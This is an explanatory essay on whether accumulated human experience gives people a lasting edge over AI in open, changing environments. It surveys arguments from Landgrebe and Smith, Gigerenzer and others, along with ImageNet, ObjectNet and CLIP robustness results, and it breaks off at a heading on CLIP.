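# Whether accumulated human learning gives a lasting advantage over AI in open, changing environments

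## The claim and how it can be tested

Accumulated learning is what a person brings to a new situation from evolution, culture and their own life. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it gives people a lasting advantage over artificial intelligence (AI). The disagreement is mostly about open environments, where nobody can list the objects, events and rules in advance. A family kitchen is one example, whereas a chessboard is a closed environment.

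The claim is that AI does well where the rules are fixed and the data plentiful, that it will fail in fully open environments, and that people keep an edge until machines gather comparable experience. The philosopher Barry Smith stated the core of it in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). He said that machine learning can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but that it does not follow that it can find the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as human brains do every day. People who make this claim can mean quite different things by it, though, and evidence that refutes one version may not refute another.

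### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version of the claim is that the human advantage is permanent in principle. Smith holds this view with Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) is the second edition of their book on the subject. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the same thesis against newer objections. They argue that mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems such as the human organism, and that more data would not change this.

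Landgrebe and Smith grant that a faulty benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) shows only that one way of measuring AI has failed. Their thesis covers every possible machine, so no run of AI failures could establish it. They predict that learning systems will not stay reliable while conditions keep shifting, and that tests using withheld and constantly renewed data will show this. A machine that passed such tests year after year would count against their thesis.

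In another version of the claim, the advantage lasts until machines have comparable experience. The roboticist Ken Goldberg makes this case for robots in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He accepts that general-purpose robots will come and asks when. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video together with the motor commands behind each movement, and the largest such dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data. The ratio is more useful as a measure of the shortage than as a forecast, because using it as a forecast means assuming that robots need as much data as chatbots and that nobody speeds up the collecting. *Limits to Learning* makes a similar prediction about every kind of intelligence, on the ground that new knowledge comes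 from trial and error.

The mildest version of the claim is that people are ahead for now, by amounts that vary by domain. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Most of his remaining doubt about what AI can do concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Amodei's company sells the systems he is forecasting, which is a reason to examine each domain separately instead of relying on his forecast.

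Goldberg and Amodei both expect the gap to shrink, but they disagree about the cause. If experience is what machines lack, a machine should do badly at any task when it has little experience of that task or similar ones. A clear case of a machine doing well at such a task would be evidence against the experience version, but not against the domain-by-domain version.

### Kinds of change

Traditional machine learning makes a closed-world assumption that all possible classes and data distributions are known and fixed (*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction*, 2025). A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters in use.

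A little notation helps. Write *x* for what the system takes in and *y* for the correct answer. The training data then follow

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) gives how often each input turns up and P(y | x) gives how the answer depends on the input. Either factor can change.

In one kind of change, only the inputs are different. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat stays the same. In the other kind, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates this with a traffic-light controller that counts the cars in each lane. If a nearby bridge closes, for example, the same count can lead to quite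 different traffic over the next few minutes.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a changed relation between inputs and answers the hardest type of shift for any system that generalises from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. People, like machines, have to learn again to cope with it. A British pedestrian in Paris looks the wrong way before stepping off the kerb because of a lifetime of crossing British roads. Where old answers have become wrong, any human advantage has to come from noticing the change sooner or relearning from fewer examples.

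A setting is non-stationary when its regularities change over time, so that past data become a worse guide. For example, a commuter's estimate that the drive takes twenty minutes becomes less accurate as new housing goes up along the road. Writers often treat non-stationarity as part of openness. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), for instance, defines open worlds as settings where unforeseen changes in rules, pay-offs or dynamics can arise without warning. The two are worth keeping apart because a setting can be non-stationary without being open, as when a card game has a short, complete list of rules but the dealer slowly adds aces to the pack.

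Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish what changes from when it changes. A shift between learning and use is like moving to an unfamiliar city, while non-stationarity is like staying in your own city as it is rebuilt. They list five things that can change for a system that learns by acting and collecting rewards: where it starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and what earns a reward. They warn that good performance under one of these changes does not establish good performance under the others. Saying that a system "copes with change" therefore means little unless the kind of change is specified.

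Novelty is a change in an environment that a system is not prepared for, such as a new object, rule or tool behaviour. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme on novelty called SAIL-ON from 2019 to 2023. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) quotes the programme's definition, which covers situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about an agent's model of the external world". The paper gives everyday examples, such as the plumbing failing or the car breaking down. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) illustrate the programme's eight types of novelty with chess. For example, the board gains columns, rooks and bishops swap starting positions, or captured pieces return after a delay.

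Whether something is novel depends on who encounters it and what they were about to do, just as a locked back door matters only to someone who planned to leave through it.

Transfer means using what one learned in one setting to succeed in another, as when someone who has only driven a small car manages to drive a van. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of adding experience: repeating a task (making the same omelette a hundred times), doing new tasks in the same environment (making other dishes in the same kitchen), and working in environments with different rules (cooking in kitchens where the equipment works differently). They argue that AI developers have mostly done the first two, and that the performance of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) therefore often collapses when the rules change,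 while people carry their skills across. This is a position paper, so others still need to test its explanation.

A zero-shot attempt is one made without any training or practice on that particular task. A traveller who has used dozens of other ticket machines is still acting zero-shot when buying a ticket from a foreign machine for the first time.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 50% of the time in new ones. If new conditions make up 10% of cases, its overall accuracy is

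0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

If they grow to 40% of cases, it is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

Only the proportions have changed, not the system, which is why *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern separately, as sub-population shift. Performance falls by 4.5 percentage points for each additional tenth of cases that are new.

Suppose a person is right 85% of the time in both conditions. The machine does better when 10% of cases are new, scoring 90.5%, but worse when 40% are new, scoring 77%. The two are equal when about 22% of cases are new, so we can't say which is better without knowing how much of the work is unfamiliar. A machine's average can also rise without any learning. For example, a delivery robot will have a better average if its owners keep it indoors on icy days, even though it has learned nothing about ice.

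### Three sources of learning and their machine counterparts

Evolution shapes what a person is born with. The nearest machine counterparts are the system's design and its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge stock of data. In the interview with Patel, Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a language model starts from random numbers while a brain starts with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs. He uses this comparison to make sense of the fact that models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any person sees. He calls the difference a genuine puzzle and guesses that it probably doesn't matter.

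A person also learns from their own experience, by burning their fingers, cooking thousands of meals and finding out which drawer sticks. For a machine, the rough equivalents are further training after the first phase and some form of memory, which may be saved notes or the text it is currently working with. Amodei thinks models learn very well from a long text they are given. They seem to learn less well from practice. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), had AI systems repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers and saw little evidence of improvement.

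People also learn from culture, which gives them recipes, counting, and the advice not to put water on burning oil. Nobody works all this out alone. For AI models, the counterpart is the text and video people have produced. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog in October 2025, said that developers train models to imitate humans and their online data, not through evolution. *Limits to Learning* also likens pretraining to copying what others have already figured out.

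So pretraining partly takes the place of evolution in Amodei's account and of culture in Karpathy's. Both seem partly right, though neither comparison is exact. They do rule out the claim that machines have no experience. Although it has never held a pan, a large language model has taken in more writing about cooking than any chef.

### Three questions and a fair comparison

The claim can be tested with evidence on how large the human advantage is now, what has narrowed it, and whether it returns when the world changes.

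Any measurement of the gap needs a date, because results on AI go stale within months. The reason a gap narrowed also matters for testing the experience version of the claim. If it closed because developers collected more of the right data, that supports Goldberg's side. If it closed through better reasoning, with little new experience of the task, Goldberg's side would need to explain why. Landgrebe and Smith would expect the gap to reopen after every change and stay open, while a gap that reopened and then shrank as new data came in would fit Goldberg's view.

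SAIL-ON had a workable design for the question about change. According to Holder and colleagues, an AI system first works through familiar cases alongside an ordinary baseline system. The evaluators then introduce a novelty at a time the system doesn't know in advance. They track how far performance falls and how far it recovers, and they score the first tenth of the later cases separately. A firewall kept the people who invented the novelties apart from the people who built the systems, since a designer who knows the novelty can build in the answer. Wibowo and colleagues also report the initial drop separately from the recovery. They are right to do so, because a person who drops from 90% to 60% and recovers to 90% within ten minutes has a different problem from a machine that drops to 80% and stays there.

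Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, applied the idea to agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They identified an assumption behind a successful solution, then changed the task so that the assumption no longer held but the goal stayed the same. For example, the folder where an agent planned to save its work might become read-only. On one set of tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Showing a human advantage would require testing people on the same changed tasks.

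Humans and AI agents would also need the same information about the change. Singh and colleagues ran a variant in which the instructions disclosed the change but gave no advice on handling it, and the agents recovered a substantial part of their lost performance. Without the disclosure, the agents had often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant. If a human tester hears about the folder beforehand and the machine does not, the comparison mostly measures the benefit of being told.

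Earlier experience is harder to account for. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* (2026) reports a proposed standard for general game-playing, under which an AI should learn a new game in roughly the time a skilled human takes, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure or massive simulation. This is a sensible test of how fast a machine learns, but it is an uneven comparison with people, because the skilled human has already spent years playing other games and a lifetime among doors, ladders and falling objects. A fair test records that history alongside the machine's training data, but does not have to correct for it. Comparing learners with no prior knowledge would not test the claim, which is about people with everything they have inherited and learned.

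The machine's history needs the same scrutiny, since a task described as zero-shot may have appeared in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. This was a strong sign that the answers had leaked into their training data and inflated their scores. The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, including tests that lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions.

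## Arguments over whether reasoning can replace experience

Tests on changed tasks can show how people and machines compare today, but some writers have tried to settle the question by argument. Landgrebe and Smith think no machine could ever cope with an open environment, however much data it had. At the other extreme, some people who worry about very powerful AI think a machine with enough reasoning power could act well in a new setting with almost no experience of it.

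### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, start from open environments. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent machine must be able to act in open environments.
2. Complex systems, such as people, animals and the weather, shape those environments.
3. Nobody can model a complex system adequately in mathematics.
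4. A machine can act only on the mathematical model it runs.
5. So no machine can cope with an open environment, and none can be intelligent.

The standard of intelligence here is low enough for an ant to meet. It comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce. On this view, it is a suitable test for a self-driving car but not for an airport train on its own closed track.

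They use "complex system" to mean something more specific than a complicated system. The variables that describe it can change, as when a child learns to swim or play tag and can suddenly do things that no earlier description covered. It is also non-ergodic, which here means roughly that watching it for longer does not reveal stable long-run frequencies. Children in a playground, for example, fall into patterns that can change at any moment for many reasons. A complex system also behaves differently in different contexts, as a housefly does when it gets around well in the open but not behind a window pane.

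A mathematical model needs a fixed list of variables, so it goes wrong when a new one appears. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco traffic, where a flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball. They think more training data would not help, because a training set is a sample, and a sample is informative only if it comes from a stable distribution. In the notation used earlier, they deny that there is any fixed P(x, y) to sample from.

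Landgrebe and Smith also argued that recorded conversations could never represent the next one, so a machine that learned from them would soon fail in ways that no person would. In 2021 they could point out that chatbots still struggled to book a room or a flight. Large language models can now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book extends the argument to these models, but the models' success has weakened it. Human conversation is as good an example of a complex system as any, and training on an unrepresentative sample of it has worked much better than the argument suggested.

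Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows only that nobody has a suitable method now. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the mathematical sense, as in the proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, while their case rests on the lack of any known method and on the opinion of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that none will come. Rapaport is right that this isn't a proof, since nobody could have foreseen calculus long before Newton and Leibniz invented it either.

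Rapaport also argues that a machine does not need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a driverless car only needs to have fewer serious ones. This is a good point about cars, but it overstates what his opponents demand. Simon (2024) explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that they count a model as adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose, and their book asks only that a machine cope about as well as people do. The two sides disagree over whether an approximate model can be good enough for a machine to do that.

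Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, poses a dilemma about whether people cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If they do, they use flawed and approximate models, and their best tools for hurricanes are computer models. Approximate models are then enough for coping, and machines can have them. If approximate models are not enough, then people don't cope either, so people have no ability here that machines lack.

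A defender could answer that people do not cope by modelling the world. Simon reads Landgrebe and Smith as holding a view like this, in which people get by through continuous interaction with their surroundings, of a kind no computer could reproduce. A surfer, for example, stays upright by responding to each push of the water, without predicting the wave. But the classic example of such interaction in this literature is the Watt governor, a spinning device that reacts to changes in a steam engine's speed to keep it steady. The governor is a machine, and it contains no model of the engine, though a steam engine is far more predictable than the sea.

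Landgrebe and Smith also argue in their book that engineering human-level intelligence would require emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which they think is impossible because these are complex systems too. Simon replies that copying one particular thing is different from making another of the same kind. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. A machine might likewise be intelligent without duplicating anyone's brain.

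These replies do not refute a more modest conclusion. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay, suggests that complexity may rule out formal safety guarantees for intelligent machines without ruling out the machines themselves. If nobody can list everything that might happen on a road, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will handle all of it. Nobody can prove this of a human driver either, but we have more than a century of evidence about how people drive.

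### The stable-world principle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a weaker claim that is easier to test. The stable-world principle, as he states it in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

He bases the principle on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a lottery, someone can list every possible future state and all its consequences. In a large world, the list is incomplete or keeps changing in unexpected ways. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so there is no sensible way to divide them over a list with unknown gaps.

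His example is a parent deciding whether to let a child swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday, however, a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. The record now has two river accidents and twelve falls, so the river still looks safer. A sensible parent ignores the record, because the crocodile means the river has changed.

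The principle predicts that complex algorithms will win at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy! but will do little or no better than simple rules at forecasting whether an offender will reoffend or how a family in difficulty will fare. Gigerenzer's main evidence is Google Flu Trends, a discontinued system that estimated flu cases from web searches. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* applies the principle to medicine and adds that common ways of using AI there also assume a single best answer, which many medical decisions do not have.

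This is mostly a comparison of complex algorithms with simple ones, though, and a computer can follow a simple rule such as "trust the latest figure" at least as reliably as a person. So a human advantage would again depend on noticing sooner that the world has changed. The parent can do this because people know things about crocodiles, such as that one that has fed in a river may well stay there, but a language model has read about crocodiles too.

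It is also hard to say in advance which situations count as stable. In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from one of his books, Gigerenzer extends the principle to all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future. People also use the past this way, so a principle this broad would limit them too. The statistician Leonard Savage thought chess too intractable for his theory of rational choice, which applies only to small worlds, while Gigerenzer counts it as stable and well-defined. Both descriptions are fair, since chess has fixed rules but far too many positions to work through. Machines still beat people at it, so the size of a problem does not by itself protect a human advantage.

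Testing the principle that machines do best in stable situations requires a measure of stability that does not depend on how well the machine did. Language models, for example, do well at open-ended conversation, which looks like a large world. If every such success is taken to show that the situation was more stable than it seemed, the principle could not be proved wrong.

### The supply of experience

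*Limits to Learning* argues that the obstacle is a shortage of data. The essay attributes most human skill to culture, because children who copy what others have found out can skip centuries of failed attempts. For example, most children learn to count so early that the skill seems innate, but hardly anyone would invent it alone. Even the cleverest person has to go back to trial and error when there is nothing left to copy.

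The essay connects this with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as developers increase its size and its training data. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters stand for positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A larger model shrinks the middle term. However large N becomes, though, the error cannot fall below E + B/Dᵇ, and only more data can reduce that last term. In the essay's terms, size represents thinking and data represent observation, so thinking alone soon brings diminishing returns.

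This limit is real but narrow, because the formula covers predicting text similar to the training text and does not give how much experience a new task requires. A reader of the essay objected that intelligence also affects how fast one learns. The author agreed that a bigger model gets more out of the same data, but said the gains shrink quickly. Reasoning can therefore replace some experience, and the disagreement is about how much.

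AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go without studying any human games and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. *Limits to Learning* treats this apparent counterexample as an exception that fits the theory, because the program played against itself and so had a practically unlimited supply of data. Self-play works because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, which makes a simulated game as good as a real one. Nobody has a set of rules that would let a computer simulate a kitchen or a stock market as exactly.

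### Franklin's men in the Arctic

The essay illustrates human dependence on inherited knowledge with Arctic explorers who starved because they did not know how to build igloos, hunt local animals or make suitable clothing, as the Inuit did. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson discuss the most famous case in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). Sir John Franklin left England in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, and his two ships entered the Arctic with 129 men. Ice trapped them near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and every man died, although Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that the British had the same mental abilities as the Inuit and about two years to use them, but lacked skills the Inuit had built up over many generations.

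There are other possible explanations. The 105 survivors abandoned the ships in April 1848. The Inuit of the region hunted in small groups, and the land might not have fed so many newcomers even if they had all been expert hunters. Illness had probably also weakened the men, though researchers disagree about how much scurvy or lead poisoning contributed.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his six companions spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to dress and travel in the cold, and survived. This fits the cultural explanation, but seven men also need much less food than 105, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of group size. The case shows how hard it is to improvise a way of life where mistakes are deadly. It is weaker evidence that fewer people with more time and a milder climate could not have reasoned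 their way to some of the same skills.

### Rules, goals and a pinball table

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay from the online debate about the dangers of advanced AI, takes the opposite side. Its author asks what information someone needs in order to find a good rule of action. Write *E* for the structure of the environment, meaning how it responds to whatever one does, and *g* for the goal. The essay's claim is that a good rule *h* depends on these two things alone:

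h = f(E, g).

Someone who thinks practice is indispensable would have to add a set of trial runs, *T*, and write h = f(E, g, T). But if *E* already covers how the environment responds to every action, the trial runs add no information. If you forgot noughts and crosses and then reread the rules, you would probably see at once, without playing any games, that the centre is a good opening square. Four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through a corner and two through the middle of a side.

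The essay explains well why practice seems indispensable. In real life nobody tells us the rules, and trying things out is often the easiest way to discover them. Quick habits are also more useful than slow reasoning in situations such as a fight. But people have had some success where failure is lethal and nobody can learn by failing, which would be hard to explain if practice were the only way to learn.

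This seems right as a claim about information, but it leaves out the computation needed to work out what the rules imply. The rules of Go determine, in principle, the best move in every position, yet AlphaGo Zero still had to play millions of games against itself. These games added no information about the world beyond what the rules had already fixed, but they were a way of doing the computation. So practice can be useful even when the structure is completely known, although a machine can then do all of it in simulation.

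Some of the essay's readers made a different objection, which is that the structure is usually the very thing people don't know. One of them used the example of an unfamiliar pinball table with an uneven surface, worn bumpers and perhaps some hidden flaws. Even on a table with known flaws, small errors grow very fast. Suppose that each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by five. If the measurement is off by 0.01 millimetres at the start, then after five bounces the error is

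0.01 × 5⁵ ≈ 31 millimetres,

which is more than the width of the ball. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would gain only about four more bounces.

A human player overcomes this by playing enough games to learn that the left bumper is weak and that the ball drifts near the top. The commenter argued that a machine with good sensors could skip most of these games. It could film the ball rolling across the whole surface from several directions, then send it into each bumper at various angles and speeds. But with only a photograph of the table, the machine could not play at expert level on its first attempt, no matter how intelligent it was, because the photograph does not show how the bumpers respond.

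The essay's author accepted most of this and took it as support, arguing that if sensors can reveal the table's structure, practice is useful only as one way of revealing it. This is a fair reply but a large concession, because the AI still has to observe this particular table, and observe it again whenever a bumper wears out or someone moves the table to a sloping floor. It doesn't have to predict the ball's whole path, though, since it can look again each time the ball returns to the flippers.

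The remaining dispute is over how much the observations already collected can reveal. The author cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which extracted far more from existing data than scientists had managed to. Those data, however, came from decades of laboratory work. Another reader pointed out that AI tools for screening drug candidates reduce the failure rate, but that most candidates still fail, many of them in tests on mice and rats. Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but eliminating them would take luck or a question that earlier experiments had already answered.

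### Written knowledge and bodily skill

*Limits to Learning* argues that people owe most of their skill to copying. If so, a machine that can copy from people has access to the same source, which counts against the idea of a lasting human advantage. For example, a chatbot can explain how to build a snow house because people who watched the Inuit build them wrote it down. The essay also argues that a model probably gains little from reading more than any person could, since a person can get most of the value of a hundred papers by skimming them and reading the best ones closely.

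The essay also describes how machines might add to what they inherit. Because AI agents are easy to copy, a large group of them working in the economy could build up their own culture and pass on whatever worked. Each discovery would still take trial and error, but thousands of agents could share the work. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas a human apprentice takes years to learn what the master knows. On this view, people's accumulated learning gives them a head start, but machines could accumulate learning too.

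Written knowledge has gaps. The explorer John Ross and his crew survived four Arctic winters near King William Island with help from the Inuit, and his account was published in 1835, ten years before Franklin sailed, but reading about seal hunting does not teach someone to do it. Philosophers call this the difference between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book adds a discussion of this distinction, which the publisher says the AI community ignores.

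Moravec's paradox is the best-known argument that people have an advantage in this kind of skill. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has refined these skills in animals over hundreds of millions of years, making them so efficient that we hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it. Most people can tie their shoelaces but would struggle to write instructions a stranger could follow.

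When Moravec was writing, programmers mostly had to spell out what a machine should do, so a skill that nobody could describe was almost impossible to program. A system that learns from examples needs recordings of the skill instead of a description, but the internet contains far more text than recordings of hand movements and the forces involved. Moravec's paradox may therefore be partly a result of what people happened to record. That would support Goldberg's view that robots lack data, and it would make the human advantage temporary.

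Some old skills are simple. A fielder running to catch a high ball can reach the right spot without calculating the ball's path, by watching the ball and adjusting their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. *Embodied Heuristics* traces this rule to predators pursuing prey and notes that it works in both changing and stable environments. Most fielders could not explain this bodily skill, but the rule can be stated in one sentence, and an engineer could build it into a robot.

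The choice of examples may also exaggerate the paradox. The contrast between chess and a toddler's skills is striking, but people rarely mention tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as predicting earthquakes. To show that the tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, someone would have to draw up a fair list of tasks first and then count how many fit the pattern.

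These objections weaken the case for treating Moravec's paradox as a law, but they do not show that bodily skill will be easy to copy. If robots mainly lack recordings to learn from, they should improve steadily as companies record more household chores done by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. If evolution has given people something that such recordings miss, such as a feel for how tightly to hold an egg, progress should level off well below human skill, however many hours companies record.

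## Recognising objects in photographs unlike the training pictures

Moravec's paradox covers seeing as well as moving, but machines can learn to see from billions of photographs on the internet. If robots are held back mainly by a shortage of recordings, machines should have come much closer to people at recognising objects than at moving. Photographs also make it simple to test machines in unfamiliar conditions, because a teapot lying upside down on a bathroom floor is still a teapot.

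### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. Its main test has 1,000 classes, such as "picket fence" and "African elephant". By 2015 some researchers were claiming superhuman accuracy on it. But they had all been scoring their models on the same test pictures for years, so nobody knew how well the models would do on new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, as similar to the original as they could make it, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, and paid online workers to repeat the original sorting task. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for a class and picked those that belonged. The team then chose ten pictures per class, 10,000 in all, that workers had picked about as often as they picked the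 original test pictures.

Every model did worse on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, a loss the team equated with about five years of progress. An obvious suspicion was that developers had tuned their models to the old test pictures. But then the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. In percentages, the scores roughly followed a straight line:

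new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made another version from the same pool, using the ten pictures in each class that workers had picked most often. The models scored about 2 points higher on this version than on the original test, and about 14 points higher on average than on the first new version, though both new versions contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs. The models were sensitive even to how clear an example of its class each picture was. The retest did not measure the effect of time, because the team deliberately avoided later photographs, in which cars and mobile phones look different.

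Part of the drop also came from the scoring. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, but the usual scoring accepts only one answer. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that pictures with several objects were more common in the new set and attributed a substantial part of the drop to this difference.

### How people did on both sets

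In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) counted any valid label as correct and tested five people on 1,000 pictures from the original set and 1,000 from the new one. The models still scored 5 to 8 percentage points lower on the new pictures, whereas each person's two scores were within one point. The best model, which had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. It scored higher than two of the five people on the original set but lower than all five on the new one.

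All five people tested had helped write the study, and they had spent two months learning ImageNet's classes, including its 118 breeds of dog. During the test they could consult a guide they had written and 100 example pictures per class. Three of them had also reviewed the test pictures more than six months earlier, but the other two had equally steady scores. Most people would probably score much lower overall, because few can distinguish similar breeds such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers.

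All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study got the same 27 pictures wrong, and only two of these were among the ten that every person missed. Of the 27, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail. On objects alone, Shankar and colleagues found that every person scored at least 96.7% on the new set, while the best model scored 89.1%. The human advantage was therefore largest for things that people have spent their lives seeing and handling.

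This advantage did not last long on the original pictures. By 2022 the best models were getting more than 97% right when any valid label counted, about the same as the best of the five people. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the answers still marked wrong and found that nearly half were acceptable, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

### Teapots on the bathroom floor

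People who post photographs online usually show a chair upright and in a room where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, wanted pictures that didn't follow these habits, so they paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects at home. They told each worker which room and camera angle to use, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to position the object. They chose these instructions at random from four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations. After discarding about half of the photographs, they had 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object.

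On the 113 kinds of object that also appear in ImageNet, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet. Accuracy differed by 15 to 20 points between the easiest and hardest backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and most of the loss disappeared when the team counted only photographs with favourable ones. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects with about 95% accuracy.

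Training on a few of the new pictures did not help the models much. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, a widely used model, on some of them. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight examples of each object, and to only 50% with 64. On other collections, eight examples typically added about 37 points. The result shows that the model could not learn to cope with odd angles from a handful of examples. It does not show that experience in general was useless, because retraining one layer leaves most of what a model has learned unchanged.

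### Effective robustness

A better model usually scores higher on familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike, so a high score on unfamiliar ones does not show that it copes especially well with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness, which subtracts the score one would have expected anyway:

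ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. β(acc₁) is the shifted-test accuracy that ordinary ImageNet-trained models reach when their standard accuracy is acc₁. An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, makes a good example. According to figures in Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, a small version of it scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on the retest. If we use the straight line from the retest as β, the expected score is

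1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 ≈ 50.2%,

which gives CLIP an effective robustness of 56.0 − 50.2 = 5.8 points. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0%. Its expected score on the retest was 66.7%, so its effective robustness was only 0.3 points. (Taori and colleagues fit β on a stretched scale, which would change these figures slightly.) ResNet-152 was still the more accurate of the two on both sets, so anyone choosing between them for pictures like these should have picked the less robust model.

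Before CLIP, almost nothing had raised this number. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 that developers had tried to make more robust. Success on artificially distorted pictures rarely carried over to natural changes such as ObjectNet's. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger and more varied collections, but the best of them gained only one or two points on these natural changes. Even this gain was unreliable, since one model trained on 300 million pictures came out slightly below zero.

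### What CLIP changed

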